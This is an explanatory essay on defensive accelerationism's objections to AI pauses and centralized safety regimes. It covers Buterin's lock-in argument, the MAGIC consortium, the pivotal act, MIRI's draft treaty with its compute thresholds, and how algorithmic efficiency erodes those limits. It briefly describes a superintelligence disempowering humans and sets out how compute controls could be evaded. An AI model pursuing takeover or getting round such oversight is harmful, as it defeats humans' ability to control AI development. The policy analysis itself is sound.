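# Defensive accelerationism's objections to AI pauses and centralized safety regimes, and the replies of pause advocates

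## What do defensive accelerationists and pause advocates each propose?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that societies should handle dangerous technology by speeding up the technologies that protect people, and should do so without concentrating power in a government, a company or anyone else. Pause advocates focus on artificial intelligence and want developers to halt work beyond some level of capability, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Leading figures in both camps think AI could lead to human extinction, but the camps disagree about what it would take to stop AI development and who would hold the technology if the attempt only partly succeeded.

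### Building for defense

The name "defensive accelerationism" comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, who published the essay *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023. He was answering a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called for more enthusiasm about technology and the markets that produce it. Buterin shares most of that enthusiasm. He points to a chart of life expectancy on which even the two world wars look small beside a century of gains, and he thinks delaying technology in general by a decade would do great harm. But he doubts that profit alone will steer inventors toward what the world most needs. He notes that the ozone layer is recovering because of an agreement between governments, the Montreal Protocol.

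The "d" stands for several words (defense, decentralization, democracy, differential), of which the first two matter most. A defensive technology makes it easier to protect people than to harm them, against threats such as viruses, hackers or swindlers. A decentralized one works without an authority that decides who gets protection and who counts as an attacker. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), a sequel to the first essay, argues that defense and decentralization need each other. When attacking is easy, people live in constant danger until someone strong offers to protect them and then keeps power permanently. Self-governing communities can survive when defending is easy, and Buterin's standard example is Switzerland, which owes part of its freedom to its mountains.

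Buterin uses an imagined pandemic in 2042 to show how this would work. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing. About 60 percent of the public puts on a mask when the tester beeps and stays home after a positive test. Together, the filters and these precautions reduce the number of people each patient infects to below one, so the outbreak shrinks without a government-ordered lockdown. The scenario is fictional, including the 60 percent figure, but real projects of this kind exist. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall, pays for research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air-quality monitoring and vaccines, on condition that the results are open source.

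Technologies can be hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin concedes that the boundary is unclear. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word people still use although they disagree about exactly what it covers.

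### Why AI is the exception

Buterin argues that AI differs from most earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that may overtake the human one. He compares this to humans surpassing monkeys, or to the origin of life. He is responding to people who dismiss worries about AI, often by saying that earlier generations also feared new machines and were wrong.

The danger is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Humans would be an obstacle because they live where the resources are and could shut the system down. The obvious remedy is to give the system a goal of caring for people. Researchers call this problem alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. In 2023,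 Buterin judged that no one knew how to do this. A pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors somewhere, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave none. Buterin calls the argument speculative, but adds that it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny and that machine learning researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent on average.

Buterin also worries about a friendly superintelligence, because he expects humans would end up as something like pets. He proposes building AI as a set of tools that extend human thinking, with people giving feedback at every step, and later connecting brains and computers directly. He doubts that competition would keep the peace, though some opponents of centralized AI want many companies to build superintelligences so that none can dominate. He has tried to create a similar balance within Ethereum, where one piece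 of software once ran more than 70 percent of the network. Its share fell below 45 percent only through deliberate effort, and he expects a self-improving AI to pull ahead much faster than any software vendor.

None of this slows AI development, as Buterin later admitted. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that the world could build its defenses first if it had fifty years, but that AI might match humans in three years and reach superintelligence in another three, so somebody must also hold back the dangerous work. In 2025 he responded by proposing legal liability for harm. In case that proved too weak, he also proposed the ability to cut the world's available compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

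It is uncertain how far Buterin speaks for anyone else. d/acc has no membership or charter, and people use the label for different things. Buterin complains that some who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and that others care about decentralized AI but neglect defense. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin, quotes Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, as defining defensive acceleration as "building better defensive technology", with no mention of decentralization. Entrepreneur First, the startup incubator Clifford co-founded, launched a program for companies building such technology. Founders in the program don't need to hold any view on an AI pause. Buterin wrote most of the d/acc texts that discuss a pause, so the case against pauses and monopolies is largely his.

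### What pause advocates have asked for

The demand for a pause reached a wide public eight months before Buterin's essay. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with over 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The pause was meant to give the laboratories and outside experts time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research continued. The letter also asked for new regulators and for liability for the harm that AI causes. Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

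Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that the letter understated the problem and asked for too little. He was worried about AI smarter than humans, and warned that a laboratory might cross the critical threshold without noticing.

Later proposals were stricter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty under which states would agree not to develop AI beyond a fixed limit of computing power, and would have to regulate AI above a separate threshold. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wanted a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations and an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear programs. Its proposal would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4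 unless the system's safety could be guaranteed, and the ban would be permanent if alignment proved unsolvable.

PauseAI proposed three tests for whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4", any one of which would be enough: more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run measures how much compute it used. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the limit, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days. Training on that scale happens in large data centers, which inspectors can find, so pause advocates prefer to define limits by compute.

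Capability thresholds become outdated as AI improves. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had removed GPT-4 from its headline demand and was asking for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". In 2026, two of its members, da Rui and Fournes, described the goal as a binding treaty with verification and a standing body to enforce it (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). They call the pause an instrument that they would drop for a better one, and they concede that a country or company pausing alone is not a lasting solution. MIRI has also drafted an agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a council initially made up of the United States and China would govern it by unanimous consent.

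The broadest appeal came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates. By 2026 the Institute reported about 134,000 signatures. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that, unlike the 2023 appeal, this one called for a ban with no end date. It is also narrower, because it covers only superintelligence. The statement does not specify who may build superintelligence once both conditions are met.

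In July 2026 the debate shifted from stopping AI development to slowing it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think people can be better prepared when it arrives, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Willison recorded 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for one (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to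 pace automated research*. No single laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Participants in the debate have since begun to call an internationally agreed and verified slowdown or halt "Plan A".

The employees' request is closer to Buterin's 2025 position than to PauseAI's, because he also wanted a way to slow or stop AI development in place before anyone decided to use it.

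### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Stopping dangerous AI" can mean at least four different things, and an objection that ruins one of them may leave another untouched.

| Arrangement | Who may build the AI in question | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause that binds everyone | Nobody, until the pause ends | The states that sign, usually with a shared inspection body | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*; MIRI's draft |
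| Licensing | Any developer with official permission | The authority that grants the permission | The approvals that PauseAI's agency would give |
| A single international developer | One joint project | The member states, which forbid rivals | The proposed "multinational AGI consortium" |
| A lead for one trusted country or company | The leader, and others only as far as they can keep up or the leader permits | The leader or its government, for instance through export controls | Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race ahead and then impose limits on China |

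Actual proposals combine features from more than one row. PauseAI's agency would also have to approve training runs above "a certain size", for which the group suggests a billion parameters. Its ban begins at a thousand times that size, so a wide range of models below the ban's threshold would still need approval. The ban has an exception for systems with a safety guarantee, which somebody has to judge. A pause "until" some condition holds can therefore turn into a licensing system when it ends.

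Open weights complicate every proposal in the table. They are a model's trained parameters, published by its developer so that anyone can run the model and change it. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so a licensing authority or a leading country that wants to keep a capability to itself has to prevent such releases. Under a pause, releasing a model's weights is harmless as long as the model stays below the pause's threshold. In 2023, Buterin wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might be combined with compulsory open source for everything else.

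Buterin had a reason to think that people might accept such a bargain. Shortly before the essay appeared, he ran nine small polls on social media asking whether respondents would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group, such as a company, a government or a multinational body, with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen fairly objects that people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence about the public. The polls do separate two policies that arguments about "AI regulation" usually treat as one. The case against a pause, which restrains all developers, has to rest on the harm from delay and on what enforcement requires, whereas the problem with a monopoly is the power it gives the one developer it exempts.

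## Why does d/acc fear that a safety regime could become a permanent dictatorship?

To stop dangerous AI work everywhere, an organization would have to know what every capable laboratory was doing and be able to overrule any of them. Buterin worries that the public could never take those powers back. He accepts that a strict regime might reduce the risk of extinction, but thinks it could raise the risk of lock-in, a political order that nobody can remove or reform from within. Well-meaning founders would offer little protection, because the regime would outlast them.

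Buterin makes the argument in pieces, across several texts. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, and they have never been able to watch everyone.
2. Surveillance and automation weaken both limits.
3. A body able to stop all dangerous AI work would have to watch and overrule people all over the world, so it would hold exactly the powers that those limits used to deny to rulers.
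4. If the same body also held the strongest AI, no rebellion, strike or rival state could remove it.
5. A regime that governments set up to prevent extinction could therefore end as a permanent dictatorship.

The argument is much stronger against a body that builds advanced AI while forbidding others to do so than against one that only enforces a ban. An inspectorate with no superintelligence of its own would still depend on the governments that fund it.

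### What has limited rulers so far

Buterin starts from a Chinese proverb, that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. A despot with a huge territory could pay attention to only a little of it, so he had to delegate to local officials, who diluted his orders. This left room for local bullies, but it also gave opponents places to hide and regroup. Modern transport then made distant places quicker to reach, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. Rulers could still watch only so much, because somebody had to read the reports and listen to the tapes, but AI can increasingly do that work. A government with good surveillance can let a protest march go ahead, identify the marchers and quietly go after them later, instead of dispersing the crowd.

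Rulers also depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that an alarm about incoming American missiles was false. In 1989 Harald Jäger, a border officer in Berlin, opened his gate to the crowd. Buterin credits such "humans in the loop" with preventing nuclear wars, opening the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. An army of robots would give nobody the chance to refuse. Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at ten in the evening, takes offense at something on Twitter at eleven and has an invasion fleet over the border before midnight. Such a dictator could also skip the years of propaganda that even Hitler needed to persuade Germans before he could start a war.

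Civilian administration may need fewer people too. When Buterin wrote, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let an elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why, and backed down within days after employees threatened to quit en masse. Buterin tells the story as a warning about small, secretive boards, but it also shows that the board's power still depended on its staff. The directors backed down because they couldn't run the company without its employees, and they could have let them leave if AI had been doing the research.

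Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* argues on economic grounds that large organizations tend to pull ahead, because someone with twice the resources can often make more than twice the progress. (If a two-to-one lead widens by just 1 percent a year, it passes five to one within a century.) Large organizations have been held back by the difficulty of coordinating many people, and by the spread of their knowledge as employees change jobs and competitors copy their products. Automation weakens the first limit by leaving fewer people to coordinate, and proprietary software weakens the second because customers can use a product without being able to inspect or change it. Buterin therefore wants governments to make knowledge spread, for example by banning the non-compete clauses that stop employees from joining a rival.

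The history of surveillance gives some reason for doubt. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, and the state collapsed anyway. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces didn't shoot. Surveillance didn't help the government when its own forces wouldn't act on what it knew. Police forces and armies still consist mostly of humans, so the argument depends on machines being able to replace them, which they can't yet do.

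### Caplan, Bostrom and world government

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument in 2008 in *The Totalitarian Threat*, based on how earlier totalitarian regimes had ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened after their early leaders died and less committed successors took over, partly because those successors could see how much richer other countries were. A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no richer country for its leaders to compare it with. Better surveillance could keep doubters out of the leadership, and medicine that extended the leader's life could delay the succession.

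Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and rose to 25 percent if it shrank to one. Caplan more or less admits that these are guesses with no model behind them, but by his numbers, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely under a single world state as in a world that stays divided. He was particularly afraid that exaggerated fears of doomsday would become the excuse for creating a world state.

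Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-edited the book in which Caplan's chapter appeared, takes doomsday more seriously than Caplan does. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and police who caught 99 percent of them would miss 80.

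Bostrom concludes that a civilization in this position might survive only by policing people before they act, and that other black balls would call for strong global governance. His extreme example of such policing is the "freedom tag", a device worn around everyone's neck that continuously sends video and sound to computers that look for suspicious behavior. He accepts that survival could require something like it, but he isn't proposing that anyone introduce it now, and he warns that even a system held in reserve creates a risk that somebody will turn it on. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a comparably severe economic collapse, so someone could follow his reasoning and still think that the tag is unjustified in cases well short of extinction.

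Buterin would rather make the policing unnecessary, just as air filters and testers make lockdowns unnecessary in his imagined pandemic. A more secure internet would also reduce the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. This is a good answer where a defense exists, but Buterin himself has doubts about it for superintelligence. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed whether disputes about AI regulation are mostly about whether anarchy or totalitarianism is scarier. Wiblin's greatest fear is AI that escapes human control, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. People who share both fears can still disagree about MAGIC if they rank them differently.

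### MAGIC and the pivotal act

MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, is one of two proposals that Buterin thinks lead toward a minimal world government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making a single laboratory the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block every other training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the limit PauseAI later suggested. Member states would also keep a directory of AI chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

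Security at the laboratory would resemble that of a nuclear weapons program. The computers would have no internet connection, and researchers would work in separate compartments, submit to "lifestyle monitoring" and face prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left, so MAGIC would deliberately stop the leakage of knowledge that Buterin relies on to keep large organizations in check. Hausenloy and colleagues want to stop it because a technique that makes small models safer might make large ones far more powerful if it got out. They want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it even with member countries.

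The consortium would first try to match existing models such as GPT-4 with designs it could prove safe, and it would stop if it couldn't. It would then build narrow systems for scientific problems such as cancer, and only after that general-purpose AI able to automate a large share of the economy. All members would share the benefits, though perhaps only some would take part in the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues say they are describing a positive vision and leave aside whether governments would agree to it.

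*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also calls for MAGIC, responds to the worry about power by arguing that the consortium would replace a race between companies with democratic oversight by the whole world, and that research would go ahead only when world leaders and experts judged it safe. This reply has some force, since the alternative may be a company whose customers and neighbors have no vote. But oversight works only while the overseers can punish the people they oversee. In its early years MAGIC would need its members' money, chips and electricity, and its scientists could resign. If it later built a superintelligence that could do the scientists' work and defeat any army, the members could still vote but could not enforce the result. They would also have promised not to build anything comparable themselves.

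Another difficulty is that the regime's members don't trust each other. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many people could accept their own government becoming "super world dictator", and suggested that they imagine a major government picked at random for the job. Governments also distrust one another's authority, so such distrust no longer looks peculiar to libertarians.

Buterin claims that MAGIC would tend to become a world government if it succeeded in building superintelligence. But governments could enforce the moratorium and let MAGIC's laboratory study safety and narrow systems without ever authorizing it to build superintelligence. The laboratory would then have no overwhelming weapon with which to defy its members.

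The second proposal is the "pivotal act", an idea associated with Yudkowsky and MIRI. A group builds a powerful AI and uses it once, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he offers as an illustration and not a plan, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Buterin describes the hoped-for result as a world where humans are still in charge and defense has become easier, which d/acc also wants. In principle, the group could give up its power the next day, so no standing government would be necessary.

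The group's power seems unlikely to end with that act. An AI that can override every government once can probably do it again, and nobody could force its owners to switch it off. Factories can also make new GPUs, so for the effect to last, the group would have to destroy the factories too, repeat the act from time to time, or leave the AI running to stop new production, and that last option is hard to distinguish from a government.

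### Weighing extinction against lock-in

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety regime would reduce the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and raise the risk of permanent lock-in by 8. If the badness of extinction is 1 and that of lock-in is *b*, the regime prevents an expected harm of 0.05 and causes one of 0.08 × *b*. It is therefore worth having only if *b* is below 0.05 / 0.08, or 0.625. That condition is met if lock-in is half as bad as extinction, but not if it is three-quarters as bad.

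| Fall in extinction risk | Rise in lock-in risk | The regime is worth having if lock-in is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 points | less than 62.5 percent as bad as extinction |
| 5 points | 2 points | less than 2.5 times as bad |
| 1 point | 8 points | less than 12.5 percent as bad |
| 5 points | none | any degree of bad |

Pause advocates can reply that people survive dictatorships and may get another chance, which extinction rules out. This is true of every dictatorship so far, but lock-in means a dictatorship that never ends, so the reply amounts to a claim that the 8-point figure is too high. If only a quarter of the dictatorships behind that figure turned out to be permanent, the rise in lock-in risk would be 2 points. Ignoring the harm done by the temporary dictatorships, which could be enormous, the regime would then be worth having unless lock-in was at least 2.5 times as bad as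 extinction.

How many dictatorships would be permanent depends on their yearly chance of collapse. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has about a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 500 years (0.99^500). If the yearly chance is 0.01 percent, the chance of lasting 500 years is about 95 percent. Ordinary tyrannies seem closer to the first case, because their leaders die, they have foreign rivals, and their soldiers may refuse to shoot. A world government with a superintelligence might be closer to the second, which is why the combination of global authority and the strongest AI matters so much to Buterin's argument.

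People also disagree about the value of *b*. A dull and stagnant world state whose citizens mostly live decent lives would be far better than extinction. Caplan thought an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and for anyone who agrees, a regime with the illustrative figures of 5 and 8 fails.

The rise in lock-in risk has to be measured against a world without the regime, which could also end in dictatorship. AI development makes surveillance, robot armies and governments with tiny staffs possible whether or not anyone sets up a safety body. A company or state that won an open race to superintelligence would be just as hard to remove as MAGIC. A pause that held back every developer would delay the tools a dictatorship could use, except where existing AI is already good enough, as it may be for reading messages and recognizing faces. So a pause might lower the risk of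 lock-in, in which case there would be no tradeoff between safety and that risk. A monopoly wouldn't have this benefit, because it would still build the technology and give it to one owner.

### Does arms control show that bans are safe?

Pause advocates often point out that governments already restrict dangerous work worldwide and that no dictatorship has resulted. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1997. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile was gone. Hausenloy and colleagues mention that governments can regulate biological weapons without anyone having to build them first.

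These regimes are good evidence against one part of Buterin's case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he predicted that once the machinery for banning superintelligence exists, people who want to ban other things, such as genetic changes that make humans more intelligent, will try to take it over. The IAEA did gain powers after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons program from its inspectors. It obtained the right to look for undeclared activities in countries that agreed to it. But it has stayed with nuclear matters for half a century, and the chemical inspectors haven't tried to run the chemical industry.

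Agencies like the IAEA are harmless because they have little coercive power, which is also a reason to prefer a pause to a monopoly. The IAEA has no bombs or army and can't arrest anyone. When it finds a violation, it reports to governments, which then argue about what to do. Ordinary citizens hardly notice it because it watches materials and facilities. If checking chips and data centers were enough, a similar inspectorate for AI would be much less powerful than the body in Buterin's argument. MAGIC, by contrast, resembles an IAEA that also owns the world's only nuclear arsenal. Even that comparison understates the danger, because a superintelligence could read people's mail and replace the civil service, which a nuclear arsenal can't do.

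The comparison is weaker on enforcement. Few private companies stood to profit from nerve gas, whereas Buterin notes that a system one step below a lethal superintelligence would be worth trillions of dollars to a company and might let a country take over the world. The pressure to cheat would therefore be greater, and resisting it would take more force. The nuclear treaty also doesn't ban the weapons for everyone. It lets five states keep theirs, and four more countries have them outside the treaty. None of the nine has been able to dominate the world, partly because the others are armed too. People who want nobody to have the technology can't rely on that check.

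Arms control has also survived serious failures. North Korea announced it was withdrawing from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its forces for further chlorine and sarin attacks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Each violation did limited damage outside the places where it happened. If a single hidden superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban would have to prevent every violation, and would need inspectors with far more reach than the IAEA has.

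## How much policing would a lasting pause need?

The amount of policing a lasting pause would need depends mostly on how much computing power it takes to build a superintelligence. If it takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can concentrate on large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, but if a gaming computer is enough, they have to search people's homes. Buterin had the second case in mind in his 2023 essay when he wrote that someone would eventually create a superintelligence unless a world government could detect and stop every small group "hacking on individual GPUs with laptops".

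He was then arguing for brain-computer interfaces, because he thought people couldn't keep superintelligence away forever and should prepare to keep up with it. As an objection to a pause, the sentence assumes that someone can build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, that researchers will find out how despite a ban, and that the ban has to be permanent. The last assumption doesn't apply to a ten-year pause, which can succeed even if someone could have broken a longer one in year thirty.

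### What MIRI's draft agreement would police

The most detailed plan for a pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The rules for each training run depend on its size. The last column below shows how long a run would take on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use widely.

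| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

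The coalition could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or safety evaluations. The ban starts at a level of training compute below that of the best models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could go on using these models, many of which are open-weight, but nobody could retrain them at large scale.

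Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and quantities, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An owner could not avoid these rules by dividing a cluster among several buildings or by linking several small clusters to train one model.

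Inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously, in person and through cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country would have to allow challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Because the governing council would have to be unanimous, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory, though their intelligence services would still look for hidden sites.

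The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train one model across many small sites, and better AI chips. The coalition would decide which research states must monitor and which they must ban. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. If a country went ahead anyway, members could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI hardware.

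Someone with a gaming computer would notice almost none of this at first. Most of the burden would fall on the owners of expensive clusters and on a fairly small profession. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000. These controls would be intrusive, but they wouldn't amount to the world government Buterin mentions.

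### How a fixed limit loses force

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would become less protective every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP to reach today, the limit is *L*, and the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year. The compute required then falls to the limit after log(*C*/*L*) / log(*r*) years. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, that is about 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and about 2.6 years if *r* is 6.

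The table extends the calculation to the draft's lower limit and to a laptop. By MIRI's figures, one H100 can do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A strong gaming laptop is perhaps thirty times slower, so it could do about 10^21 in a year.

| A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today comes within reach of | 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run at the ban's limit, 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
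| A run that needs no approval, 10^22 FLOP | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4 years |
| A laptop running for a year, about 10^21 FLOP | 16.6 years | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 5 years |

These figures ignore memory, which would be a serious obstacle on a laptop. They also don't apply directly to superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute it would take. If it took 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, every number in the column for 3 times a year would rise by 8.4 years.

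Researchers don't agree on *r* either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Computing power also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so with that figure the cost of a given result falls almost fourfold a year.

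Of two papers from the end of 2025, one suggests a higher estimate and the other a lower one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper had few cases to work with and calls the method "quite unreliable", so the 400 is best ignored, but the median is a reason not to treat 6 as the upper limit.

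*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a lower rate. It puts the total gain over roughly a decade at about 3,360-fold, or a little over 2 times a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. The gain also depended heavily on scale. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have yielded a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from better hardware. Better methods therefore helped tiny runs much less than large ones, which suggests they would be less help to someone trying to build a superintelligence at home. But a gaming laptop gets through 10^16 FLOP in about five minutes, so the finding doesn't show how much better methods would help a hobbyist who trained a model for a year. Future methods also may not favor large runs in the same way.

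On the evidence so far, a limit on training compute would probably delay a result that now takes a hundred times the permitted compute by two to seven years. After that, other measures would have to supplement the limit.

### Lower the limit or restrict research

One way to help is to keep lowering the limits. If efficiency triples every year, preserving the original protection would mean cutting the 16-chip threshold for registering a cluster to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 after three. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They aren't sure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, so even the threshold they propose would be hard to enforce.

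*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, similarly concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size of facility that matters shrinks. Inspectors can still prevent violations at known facilities, and governments can still stop people from acquiring large new resources, but neither measure helps against a cluster that nobody has found.

If the trend went on long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. They therefore accept much of Buterin's argument. A pause that limits only hardware would eventually either stop working or require inspections of people's homes. They reject both outcomes, so they want to restrict research.

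An algorithm is much harder to inspect than a data center, though, because it has no power use to monitor and a researcher can carry the main idea across a border in his head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 possible ways to check that researchers are complying, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and conventional intelligence gathering. Scher says some of them aren't ready to use and others might prove undesirable. Search warrants and spying on scientists are closer to what Buterin fears than a register of chips is, even if they affect thousands of people rather than billions.

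Restrictions on research also have to work almost all the time, because progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, according to a 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite. At the usual rate of a threefold reduction per year, that is nearly two years of progress from one invention. A similar discovery during a pause could make the limits obsolete before the coalition had time to lower them. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches unlike current machine learning, which a few researchers might pursue on commonly available computers. They point out that humans learn from far less data than AI models do, so there are presumably much more efficient methods. This is the best reason to take the laptop claim seriously, because it shows that the claim could come true, though not when.

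### Factories, fewer discoveries and an end date

Pause advocates have three answers, and they work best together.

Governments can put the main controls where chips are made. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, probably making most AI chips in only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the specialized memory. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and the coalition could cap annual production, all without searching homes. A country that wanted to cheat would have to build its own supply chain, which is slow and conspicuous, although China has already begun to develop one.

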